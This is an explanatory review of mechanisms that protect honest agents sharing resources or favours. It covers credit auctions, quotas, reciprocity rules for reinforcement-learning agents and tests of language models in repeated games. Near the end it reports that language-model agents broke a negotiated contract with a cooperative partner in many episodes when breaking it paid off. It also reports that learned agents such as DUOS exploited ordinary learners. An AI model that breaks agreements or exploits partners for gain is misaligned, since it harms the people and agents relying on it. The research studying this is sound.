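When research labs share a telescope, one lab can do another a favour by giving up its turn when the other's need is more urgent. Only the lab claiming urgency knows whether its need is real, and a lab that always claims urgency gets more turns. Chips can keep two partners honest, but in a larger group several agents can lie together. Can an operator who has no way to check claims still protect an honest agent when all the others lie or collude?

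### A quota on urgent claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposed treating many separate decisions as a single problem. With only one decision, every agent has a reason to say it matters greatly. With two, the operator can ask each agent which matters more. With many, the operator can give each agent a quota, so that it claims an urgent need exactly as often as it would be expected to have one.

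Suppose Alice and Bob share a machine for 100 rounds and submit all their claims in advance. In each round, each has an urgent need with probability 0.2, independently of the other. A turn is worth 3 to an agent with an urgent need and 1 otherwise. The operator gives the turn to whoever claims an urgent need, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If both report honestly, each can expect a total of 86, compared with 70 if a coin decided every round. Without a quota, Bob could claim an urgent need every time. An honest Alice would then get turns only by winning the toss in her urgent rounds, for a total of about 30.

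With a quota of 20 urgent claims each, Alice's expected total has two parts:

- In the 20 rounds that Bob claims, she gets a turn only if she has an urgent need and wins the toss, which brings her 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 6.
- In the other 80 rounds, she gets every turn she urgently needs and half of the rest, which brings her 80 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1) = 80.

The total is 86 again, whichever rounds Bob picks and whether or not his claims are true. Lying only hurts Bob, because if he scatters his 20 claims at random, he still gets about 50 turns but his expected total falls to 70.

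Alice's number of urgent needs will typically differ from her own quota of 20 by about three, so she has to misreport in that many rounds to fit the quota. This lowers her expected total from 86 to about 84.4. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced misreports shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds she would lose about 0.2% of her expected total instead of 2%. The method also works when agents make their claims one round at a time, if they are patient enough.

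Their theorem covers any number of agents and any efficient way of making the decisions. An agent that reports as honestly as its quota allows gets close to its target payoff, whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened a bound in the published definition of honest reporting, but the theorem still holds. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, say that linking protects agents only in equilibrium, which overlooks the theorem's guarantee to honest agents when others play differently.

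With three or more agents, quotas alone allow some collusion. If Bob and Carol each have 20 claims over 100 rounds and make them independently, their claims will coincide about four times, so together they cover about 36 rounds. By coordinating, they can cover 40, which lowers honest Alice's expected total from about 66 to 64. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore have the operator check whether the claims within each group of agents coincide about as often as they would if the agents' needs were independent. If not, the operator replaces the group's claims with random ones. Over 100 rounds, a pair whose claims never coincide would stand out, but a pair whose claims coincide twice could easily be honest, so the check becomes reliable only over many more rounds.

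The protection also depends on Bob not knowing when Alice's needs are urgent. If he could make all his claims in the same rounds as hers, her expected total would fall to 70, no better than tossing a coin every time.

In practice, the operator also has to know how often each agent's needs are urgent. If Alice has 30 urgent needs in 100 rounds, a quota of 20 makes her misreport ten of them. But if the operator asks agents how often they urgently need the machine, they have a reason to exaggerate.

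### Credits in place of quotas

With an artificial currency, the operator no longer needs this information. Each agent gets a budget of credits and decides which turns to spend them on. Spent credits disappear, whereas scrip would be paid to whoever gave up the turn.

An agent's fair share, α, is the fraction of turns that the operator wants it to have, and all shares add up to 1. Its ideal utility is the most it could gain per round if it had no competitors but could take no more than a fraction α of the turns. Suppose five labs have equal shares, so α is 0.2, and the value of a turn to Alice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Ideally, she would take only turns worth at least 8. These are worth 9 on average, so her ideal total over 100 rounds is 20 × 9 = 180.

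Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, proved that each agent can secure half of its ideal utility, however the needs of the agents are distributed. The mechanism is a repeated auction:

1. At the start, each agent gets credits equal to its fair share times the number of rounds. Here, each lab gets 20.
2. In each round, agents submit bids no larger than the credits they have left.
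3. The highest bidder gets the turn and pays its bid. The others pay nothing.
4. Credits left over at the end are worthless.

Alice bids 2 credits when a turn is worth at least 8 to her, and nothing otherwise. The first five rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Value to Alice | Her bid | Highest other bid | Who gets the turn | Alice's credits | Others' credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 20 | 80 |
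| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Another lab | 20 | 79 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1.5 | Alice | 18 | 79 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2.1 | Another lab | 18 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 2 | 2.1 | Another lab | 18 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Alice | 16 | 74.8 |

In round 3, another lab paid enough to shut Alice out of a turn she didn't want. The guarantee relies on the others wasting credits in this way. They have to bid more than 2 to block Alice, so their combined 80 credits can block her in at most 40 rounds. They can't tell in advance which turns she will want, so she will want about a fifth of the remaining 60, or 12. Her 20 credits pay for ten of these, which is half of the 20 turns she wanted.

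This argument still holds if the other labs collude, because it already treats them as a single opponent with all their credits. Chance makes Alice's average slightly lower than ten in such a short game, but the shortfall becomes negligible over a long one.

Half of the ideal can be worse than a fixed rota. In this example it is 90, while a rota would give Alice 20 turns worth 5 on average, or 100 in all. Credits are more useful when needs are rare. If a turn is useful to Alice in only one round in five, a rota gives her only four useful turns out of 20, while the auction guarantees about ten.

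### How much an agent can guarantee

An agent that always bids the same amount can't guarantee more than half. If it bids more than 2, it runs out of credits too soon, and if it bids less than 2, the others have enough credits to block it in more than half of the rounds.

Lin and colleagues raised the guarantee to 2 − √2, or about 59%, by having Alice choose each bid at random between 0 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41. If the others bid 1 in every round, their credits last for almost the whole game, and they beat 41% of her bids. If they bid 2 in every round, they beat 83% of her bids but run out of credits about halfway through, after which she gets every turn she wants. She gets about 59% of her ideal in both cases. No strategy that draws every bid from a fixed distribution can guarantee more than 60%.

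Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, reached 62.5% with a simpler auction. Each agent either requests the turn or doesn't, and the operator picks one of the requesters at random. If k agents request the turn, the winner pays (8/3) × k/(k + 1) credits, which is about 1.33 credits for a single requester and 2 for three. Alice only has to request the turns in her best fifth.

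However, if everyone follows this strategy, agents have credits left over at the end, so each could do better by requesting more often. Raising all prices by about 2% removes this incentive when agents have equal shares. The guarantee then falls to about 61%, but each agent gets at least 63% when everyone follows the strategy.

An operator can also allocate turns without credits. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023) give each turn to the requesting agent that has had the fewest turns so far relative to its fair share. An agent with fair share α can guarantee itself a fraction 1/(2 − α) of its ideal by requesting the fraction α of turns it values most. For a share of 0.2, this guarantee is 56%. An agent can often raise its guarantee by adapting its requests to its own needs. For example, when Alice values turns anywhere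 from 0 to 10, requesting the half she values most raises her guarantee to 69%.

No mechanism can do much better than 62.5% for every pattern of needs. Suppose each of the five labs needs the machine in one round in five, at random and independently of the others. Nobody needs it in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of rounds, so it can be useful in at most 67 rounds out of 100. The five ideals add up to 100 useful rounds, so the labs can get only 67% of their ideals on average. As the number of labs grows and each needs the machine proportionally less often, this falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which Fikioris and colleagues prove is the most that any mechanism can guarantee to everyone.

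*A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, preprint, September 2026) claims a guarantee that reaches this limit in the original auction. The agent adjusts its bids to the number of rounds left and its current share of the remaining credits. If Alice is one of n agents with equal shares, she can guarantee herself what she would get on average if she shared the machine with n − 1 copies of herself and it always went to whichever needed it most. Csóka's formula implies at least 1 − 1/e of the ideal utility for any pattern of independent needs, and often much more. No other way of allocating the turns could give every agent more than 1.283 times its guarantee.

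The table gives Alice's guaranteed totals in the two examples, scaled to 100 rounds of a long game.

| Rule | Turns worth anything from 0 to 10 (ideal 180) | Turns useful in one round in five (ideal 20 useful turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rota | 100 | 4 |
| Auction, always bidding 2 | 90 | 10 |
| Auction, random bids | 105 | 11.7 |
| Request or not, with subsidised prices | 113 | 12.5 |
| Fewest past turns first | 125 | 11.1 |
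| Auction, Csóka's adaptive bids | 167 | 13.4 |

No rule could guarantee five labs with the same pattern of needs more than the last row shows, because that row equals an equal share of what perfect allocation would achieve. If the proof is correct, it settles how much an agent can guarantee when each use lasts one round and needs are independent.

### Needs that last or follow a pattern

Some experiments take longer than one round, and a lab gains nothing from completing only part of one. The plain auction handles these badly because a lab can book the machine for a long time for almost no credits if nobody else wants it when the lab bids. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, solve this by setting a minimum price of 2 credits per round for longer bookings. Each agent can then guarantee itself half of its ideal utility, by much the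 same argument as before.

They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than half in general. Suppose many labs have rare needs that each last 30 rounds, and a lab must start at once or lose its chance. If the labs' ideals add up to constant use of the machine, it will stand idle for about 30 rounds on average between uses. Each use also lasts 30 rounds, so the machine is in use only about half the time.

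Needs can also carry over from one round to the next. A biologist who needs the microscope today may well need it tomorrow, so others can watch her requests and block her when she is likely to ask again. Fikioris and colleagues measure how independent needs are between rounds with a number γ. If γ is 1, needs in different rounds are independent. If it is 0.5, every situation an agent could be in this round is at least half as likely as usual, whatever its situation was in the last round. With γ = 0.5, an agent with a small share can guarantee about 17% of its ideal under their rule, and can't guarantee more than 33%. It has to make fewer requests than its share allows, so that its requests reveal less about its future needs.

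Their guarantee also holds at every point in the game, so the operator can restart whenever an agent joins or leaves, with little loss to the others. The auctions need a fixed end date because credits have to last until then.

The next table shows which assumptions these papers relax.

| Assumption | What later work changed |
|---|---|
| The operator knows how often each agent has urgent needs | Credits remove this, but each agent must still know its own pattern of needs |
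| Each use lasts one round | Banerjee and colleagues remove this |
| An agent's needs are independent from round to round | Fikioris and colleagues relax this, with a weaker guarantee |
| The set of agents and the end date are fixed | Fikioris and colleagues relax this by allowing restarts |
| One agent's needs are independent of the others' | Still needed |
| The operator knows each agent's fair share | Still needed |
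| The operator is honest | Still needed |

The remaining assumptions matter a lot. If all five labs want the telescope on the same 20 clear nights out of 100, they can get on average only a fifth of their ideals, even if everyone is honest.

False identities can shrink an agent's fair share. If the operator divides the credits equally among names and one lab registers 15 extra ones, Alice's share drops from a fifth to a twentieth. She is still guaranteed the same fraction of what she could gain from her share of the turns, but that share is now five turns instead of 20.

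A dishonest operator could destroy the guarantee by leaking bids. If the others knew in advance when Alice would bid 2, they could outbid her in all 20 of those rounds for just over 40 credits, about half of what they have. Csóka's model makes winners, payments and remaining credits public after each round, which would let agents check the accounts but wouldn't reveal a leak.

### Comparison with a limit for each partner

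The labs could instead use a rota and swap turns under a running balance with each partner. If the other four never gave up a turn, the balance would limit how many turns Alice gave away. But she would still have only the four useful turns the rota happened to give her, while the auction would guarantee her ten or more. A limit for each partner protects an agent against loss, and these mechanisms also guarantee it part of what it could gain from sharing.

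They can do this because the operator controls the resource. When Alice wins an auction, she gets the telescope whether or not the other labs want her to have it. An operator can't allocate a lift to the airport this way, because somebody has to be willing to drive. Budgets therefore work better for sharing equipment than for favours that require a partner's effort.

The value balance also gives a stricter guarantee, because it caps the loss in every possible sequence of events. The guarantees for shared resources hold only on average, so an unlucky agent can get less than the guaranteed amount. The balance also works without an operator, agreed shares or any regular pattern of needs.

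### Testing the guarantees on real agents

In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin and colleagues simulated groups of 2 to 30 agents over 100,000 rounds. When every agent used fixed bids of 2, each got about half of its ideal. When every agent used random bids, each got close to the most that any allocation could achieve. One agent using random bids against opponents that always bid 1 got at least the guaranteed 59% of its ideal. But every agent in these simulations followed a set strategy.

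A test with people or trained agents would need to show that the protection holds against opponents who look for weaknesses. Researchers could assign each participant private values for the turns, so that the researchers would know everyone's ideal utility. One of five participants would follow Alice's strategy. The other four could talk to each other and would earn more the less she got. If her average over many games fell clearly below half her ideal utility, the opponents must have found a way to predict her bids or get round the rules. In a single game of 100 rounds, bad luck could easily leave her with eight useful turns instead of ten, so one poor result would be weak evidence that the protection had failed.

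The researchers would also have to let participants choose their own strategies, since a guarantee helps only agents whose strategy provides it. People may misjudge how often they will have urgent needs and spend their credits too early. Comparing the participants' results with those of a rota, using the same values, would show whether the credits were worth the extra effort. Another version could give everyone urgent needs in the same rounds, a case in which the theory does not guarantee any protection.

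Universities already use artificial currencies to allocate places on courses, and food banks use them to share out donations. These uses show that people can manage a budget of credits, but not that the budget protects an honest participant from a group trying to shut it out. Records from these systems could still show how often participants' needs coincide, and therefore how much of the guarantee would hold in practice.

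## Partners trained by reinforcement learning

A count balance works if the giver can recognise a favour and loses nothing by refusing one. Many situations don't meet these conditions. One example is Coins, a computer game in which two players collect coins on a 5 × 5 board. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A favour means leaving the other player's coins alone, which takes many moves and is hard to tell from being too far away to reach them. A player also can't refuse to deal with a partner who keeps taking its coins, because they share the board.

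Partners in such games are usually agents that have learned how to act. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nobody writes the policy by hand, so even the agent's designers may not know how it would treat a generous partner.

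### Why learners seldom discover reciprocity

Suppose two agents start learning the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, and neither yet responds to what the other does. Both learn not to help, because helping increases an agent's own total payoff only if it raises the partner's chance of helping next by more than c/b = 1/3, and untrained policies are seldom that responsive.

Learning to return favours is harder still. An agent does best by always refusing a partner that ignores its behaviour and always helping a partner that plays tit for tat, so it gains nothing in either case by making its help conditional. Conditional help benefits the agent by changing how the partner behaves, but an ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

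Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The policies could respond to the previous round, so tit for tat was available, and every game began as if both players had just helped. Even so, the learners reliably came to help each other only when the researchers made refusing so unrewarding that helping was better even in a single round.

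Reciprocity does better under evolution than under reinforcement learning with a single partner, where the learner has no one else to cooperate with. In an evolving population, a few tit-for-tat players among non-reciprocators lose once to each non-reciprocator and then prosper by helping one another.

### Approximate Markov tit for tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built reciprocity in. Their agent learns how to cooperate and how to be selfish, and a fixed rule switches between the two. They called it approximate Markov tit for tat, after Markov games, in which the current state and the players' actions determine the chances of what happens next. It works as follows:

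1. Two copies of an agent train together, each earning only its own points. This produces a selfish policy. Another pair trains with each copy earning the points of both, which produces a cooperative policy.
2. In the real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Each time the partner moves, the agent works out what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place.
3. If the moves differ, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from each move, with both players cooperating from then on. The difference in the partner's average points is its estimated gain from deviating.
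4. The agent adds this gain to a running debt.
5. Once the debt passes a threshold T, the agent runs more simulations to find how many turns of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the debt, where α is greater than 1.
6. The agent plays selfishly for that many turns, resets the debt to zero and cooperates again.

The third step lets the agent tolerate a partner who cooperates in an unfamiliar way, such as taking a different route to the same coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a stricter rule, under which the agent became selfish forever after the first unexpected move. Two players using it averaged 2 points each in Coins, no better than two selfish players.

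The table shows the row player's average total in Coins over 1,000 games.

| Player | Against cooperative | Against selfish | Against approximate tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Approximate tit for tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A partner facing the approximate tit-for-tat agent scores 65 points by cooperating and only 32 by being selfish, so the rule gives it an incentive to cooperate. But the agent scores 16 points less against a selfish partner than a selfish player would.

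They also tried a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so both do best by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. Against a selfish partner, the agent averaged −11 points, compared with −7 for a selfish player and −26 for a cooperative one. The agent therefore did 4 points worse than the selfish player, though the paper's summary gives the difference as 1. These early results come from small networks, but the switching rule doesn't depend on network size.

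However, the rule doesn't cap the total loss. In the donation game with T = 0, a non-reciprocator gains 1 by refusing to help. If the giver then refuses for one turn, the non-reciprocator loses the 2 it would have gained from mutual help, which is enough punishment if α is below 2. The giver then cancels the debt and helps again, so the non-reciprocator receives 150 favours in 300 rounds and 1,500 in 3,000. A count balance would have kept the debt until the partner repaid it.

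Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a partner can exploit their agent endlessly in an infinite game, and suggest raising α after each punishment. If each punishment lasted twice as long as the one before, the non-reciprocator would get only 9 favours in 300 rounds and 12 in 3,000. But an honest partner who made occasional mistakes would face the same increasingly long punishments.

The debt also measures the partner's gains, whereas a value balance measures the giver's losses. A partner who harms the giver without benefiting adds nothing to the debt, and one who gives up a point to make the giver lose five reduces it. The rule is designed for selfish partners, and a spiteful one could do unlimited damage without triggering punishment.

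### When the partner's actions are hidden

Sometimes the agent can't see what its partner does. In the game Fishery, two players fish on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1 point, but 3 if it survives to reach the other side, so each player should leave young fish for the other. A player with a poor catch can't tell whether its partner was greedy or it was just unlucky.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, dealt with this by having the agent look only at its own payoff. It cooperates as long as its average reward is above

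(1 − λ) × (its average when both cooperate) + λ × (its average when only it cooperates),

and otherwise plays the selfish policy. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In Fishery it was 0.05.

In the donation game, the two averages are 2 and −1, so λ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 1.85. A partner who never returns favours gets only one. A partner who refuses in the first round has to do three favours in a row to bring the giver's average above the threshold, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". A partner who has cooperated for 1,000 rounds can take 53 unreturned favours before the giver stops.

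As long as the threshold isn't negative, the giver's loss since the start never exceeds c in this game, because after the first round the giver helps only when its total payoff is positive, and refusing can't lower that total. Keeping the threshold from going negative requires λ ≤ 1 − c/b, which is also the highest rate at which generous tit for tat can forgive. If λ is 0.8, the threshold falls to −0.4, and the giver can lose about 0.4 per round to a partner forever.

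The cap doesn't hold in Fishery or Pong, where a partner can still hurt an agent that has turned selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that their agent does as well in the long run as it would if both players were selfish, provided the partner plays whatever is best for itself. They say the rule gives no general guarantee against an adversarial partner.

Luck also delays the agent's response to a selfish partner. In ordinary Pong, the agent scored 4.6 points less against a selfish partner than a selfish player would, compared with 5.2 less for approximate Markov tit for tat in the same tournament. In a modified version, a player who conceded lost 20 points with probability 10%, instead of always losing 2. The expected loss is the same, but after the partner has scored seven times there is still a 48% chance that the agent has lost nothing. In games of 1,000 steps with this rule, the agent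 scored 12.2 points less against a selfish partner than a selfish player would, and its partner did better by being selfish. Approximate Markov tit for tat, which estimates the harm as soon as the partner acts, scored 3.1 points less.

### How errors in the estimates weaken the bound

Estimating harm in advance has its own problem, because the errors add up. Suppose the simulations understate the partner's gain by e points at every step. Over n steps, the partner can really gain as much as

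T + ne

before the agent responds. With e = 0.05, this allows an extra 50 points in 1,000 steps, and in Coins every point gained by taking the agent's coins costs the agent 2. If the simulations overstate the gain by the same amount, an agent with T = 1 will punish a perfectly honest partner about every 20 steps.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulations give the right answer on average only if there are enough of them and they run long enough. The agent never counts harm that appears after a simulation ends. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a network to predict the partner's points directly, which is much faster than simulating. But cooperative players never take each other's coins, so games between them contain no examples of the moves that matter most. The researchers had to add games with selfish and random moves, and the network still maintained cooperation less well than simulation did.

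An agent could keep estimation errors from accumulating by having a fallback policy. Suppose it can estimate the least that this policy would earn on average from any position, whatever the partner did. It cooperates only if, even after the worst possible next move, its points so far plus this minimum would be no more than L below what the fallback guaranteed at the start. Otherwise it switches to the fallback for the rest of the game. This caps its average loss at L against any partner. If the estimates are wrong by up to e, the cap rises to at most L + 2e, however long the game lasts, because the agent relies on only two estimates, one at the start and one at the switch.

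That makes e the important number, but it is hard to estimate because the estimate has to hold for whichever partner is worst for the fallback policy. A selfish policy from ordinary training was trained only with other selfish players.

### Agents that learn to reciprocate

Other researchers have tried to get the network itself to reciprocate. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) presented an algorithm that does this during play. When the reciprocating agents learned alongside selfish ones, in a two-player game and in five-player dilemmas, the whole group became more cooperative.

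In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Bowen Baker randomly varied how much each agent's reward depended on the rewards of others. The agents were uncertain about these weights, so they had a reason to find out how a partner would treat them, and reciprocity emerged. Such joint training doesn't show how much an agent could lose once its training is finished, because the partners adapt to a policy that is still changing.

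Opponent-shaping methods take into account that the partner is learning too. The first such method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), assumes that the partner will adjust its policy slightly to increase its own payoff. The agent then chooses the policy that will give it the highest payoff after that adjustment. Returning favours becomes worthwhile in training because it leads the partner to help more.

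But an agent that can shape its partner can also exploit it. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to find a learning rule called DUOS instead of designing one by hand. They tested it on a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, in 50 matches of 20 rounds. Two DUOS agents helped each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. An ordinary learner facing DUOS ended up helping in 93% of rounds, while DUOS helped in 16%.

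The ordinary learner averaged 0.90 points per round over all 1,000 rounds. Always refusing would have earned it 1 point per round, so it lost about 100 points in total. A count balance with k = 2 could have lost at most 2 points.

John Zhou, Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao proposed a method closer to a running balance in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation from Self-Interested Agents* (2024). Their agent, the Reciprocator, gets an extra reward for raising a partner's payoff after the partner has helped it, and for lowering that payoff after the partner has harmed it. In Lee and colleagues' tournament it came seventh of nine and averaged 1.08 points against an ordinary learner, which got 1.93. Lee and colleagues could reproduce its published behaviour with the released code in all eight runs, but in none with the formula printed in the paper.

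### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the training signal. A player's advantage from a move is how much better it does than it would on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage A is positive. Advantage alignment replaces A with

A + βγXB,

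where B is the partner's advantage from the current moves, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the effect. X is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones discounted more.

In the donation game, helping lowers A by 1 and raises B by 3 compared with refusing. Training therefore encourages the agent to help if X is above c/(βγb), which is 0.37 with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If payoffs have been worse than expected and X is negative, training discourages helping more than usual. X resembles a value balance with its sign reversed, except that it fades and measures payoffs against expectations. But X only affects training. The trained policy doesn't have to check any balance before it helps, so its losses are not capped.

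The derivation assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own return and favours actions that bring it more. The agent also has to estimate the partner's payoffs. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA contains a term of the same kind, and that advantage alignment leaves equilibria unchanged. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium of the repeated donation game, so advantage alignment does not push two agents that have settled into it towards helping, a drawback the paper doesn't dwell on.

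They tested the method in four environments:

- In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit for tat.
- In a version of Coins on a 3 × 3 board, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors did not exploit them.
- In a negotiation game, two players bid for items that they value differently. Ordinary learners bid high for everything. Learners that trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage-alignment agents avoided both problems.
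- In Commons Harvest, seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the agent shared the orchard with two greedy players. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and a reference agent scores 1, the agent averaged 1.63, while the best alternative reached 0.94.

The last result is impressive for a game that the agents see only as pixels, though it comes from the best of ten training runs. The prisoner's dilemma result is less secure, because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it in any of their six runs. The original team had not released code for that experiment, so their reconstruction may be at fault, but Lee and colleagues left the method out of their tournament.

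*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version of the method for more than two agents, which multiplies X by the sum of all the other agents' advantages. X is the same for every partner, so if three partners help and a fourth only takes, the formula encourages the agent to benefit all four. The network may still learn to tell them apart, but the formula sets no separate limit for each. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to language models and reports average rewards per step.

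### What an exploiter test would have to measure

An average score against a set of ready-made partners says little about the worst partner. The table shows how researchers tested the main methods.

| Method | Ready-made partners | Partner trained against the finished agent | Main figures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit for tat | Cooperative, selfish and reciprocating policies | Yes, in Coins only | Average totals |
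| Payoff-based cooperation | Cooperative, selfish and reciprocating policies | No | Average totals |
| Advantage alignment | Other learned agents, fixed strategies and greedy apple-pickers | No | Average returns |
| DUOS | Other learned agents | Yes | Average scores, and the exploiter's average gain |

In the Coins test, Lerer and Peysakhovich froze their agent and let a new learner train against it. The learner came to cooperate, whereas learners facing an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. They couldn't repeat the test in Pong because the training was unstable.

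Lee and colleagues' test was tougher because their exploiter could see the agent's current policy before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter earned about 0.08 points per round more than tit for tat would have earned against the same agent. At that rate, the difference over the test's 2,000 rounds would be about 160 points.

Their results also show that tournament scores can be misleading. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and both do worst if neither swerves. A DUOS rule trained on Chicken scored 2.11 per round in the tournament, and one carried over from the prisoner's dilemma scored 1.81. But an exploiter earned 0.89 more per round than tit for tat did against the rule trained on Chicken, and only 0.02 more against the one carried over.

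Even this measure can miss a large loss, because it counts only what the exploiter gains. Suppose a partner exploits an agent in half of all rounds and both refuse in the rest. With Axelrod's payoffs, the partner averages 3 points per round, the same as it would get from mutual help, so its gain over tit for tat is zero. The agent averages 0.5, and after 1,000 rounds it is 500 points worse off than if it had always refused.

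To test whether an agent's losses are capped, researchers could freeze the agent, including any rule by which it learns during play, and train many exploiters against it from different starting points. Some exploiters would try to earn as much as possible and others to make the agent lose as much as possible. In games involving chance, each exploiter should play many times. Researchers would then report the agent's worst cumulative loss, measured both from the start and from its peak, in games of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. If the worst loss levelled off as the games got longer, the agent's losses might be capped, but if it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, they would not be.

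The exploiters would also need to be tested. In the donation game, a competent exploiter should be able to cause a loss of exactly 2 against a count balance with k = 2, and about 200 over 300 rounds against generous tit for tat. If it can't, its failure to hurt a more complicated agent is weak evidence that the agent limits its losses. The researchers should also report how the agent does with honest partners, since an agent that never helps would easily pass a test based only on losses to exploiters.

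Exploiter tests cannot prove that an agent's losses are capped, because a better exploiter may always be found. Where favours are easy to recognise and refusing to give one is harmless, the giver can guarantee a cap by tracking the balance of favours outside the network. The network still chooses whom to help and when, but a few lines of ordinary code block any favour that would exceed the limit. In a game like Coins, that code would also need a safe policy to fall back on, and exploiter tests are the best available way to find out how safe that policy is.

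## Partners that are language models

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. It can act for a person or a firm by writing messages and commands. Unlike the agents in Coins, it can write messages arguing for another favour. Its behaviour may also change when someone rewrites its prompt (the instructions and other text it works from) or when its developer releases a new version.

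A giver dealing with a language model needs to know whether the model returns favours. Many givers will themselves be language models, so it also matters whether they stop helping partners that do not return favours, and whether those partners can persuade them to continue.

### Returning favours

Early results suggested that language models were harsh partners. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One partner refused in the first round and helped in all the others, but GPT-4 never helped it again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that this partner would refuse once and help from then on, GPT-4 refused in every round, which earns the most points against such a partner. But it started helping again in round 3 when they told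 it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Newer models differ widely in how they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models chose between options labelled with neutral letters and knew how many rounds there would be, usually ten. The table shows how often some of the models helped, depending on what their partner had just done.

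| Model | After the partner helped | After the partner refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first four behave roughly like tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano hardly reciprocates, and Llama 3.3 rewards partners for refusing. The figures for the strongest models are rough because those models played only fixed strategies such as tit for tat, each once per game.

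Models that otherwise look alike behave differently in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still helped 57% of the time in round 10, when the partner could no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro helped more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10.

These differences affect what a giver with a limit gains more than what it can lose. A giver with a count balance of 2 does GPT-5 Nano two favours and then stops. When Gemini 3 Pro refuses in the last round, a giver that was level with it loses one favour, which could still be a large loss if the stakes have been rising.

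A model's past behaviour is a poor guide to its next version's. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. A firm that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would lose a cooperative agent, since refusals rose from about 50% to 94% between the two. Affonso mistakenly warns that the new model would refuse 33 times more often, but 33-fold is the drop in helping from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

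Experience with people is also a poor guide to how language models will behave. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in roughly 20% to 50% of cases. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and found none in that range. Each model either cooperated far more than people do or didn't cooperate at all.

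A partner that returns favours in a simple game may still break an agreement when doing so is profitable. In a simulation from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), two models negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out, alternating between weeks of payment and weeks of production. Prices, spoilage and delivery losses vary randomly, and nothing forces either side to comply. The models broke the contract with a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes, and continued to break it when it became easier to keep. Instructing them not to break it, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut this rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models then earned significantly less, so an operator who cares only about profit has a reason to leave the instruction out.

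### Does reasoning make models selfish?

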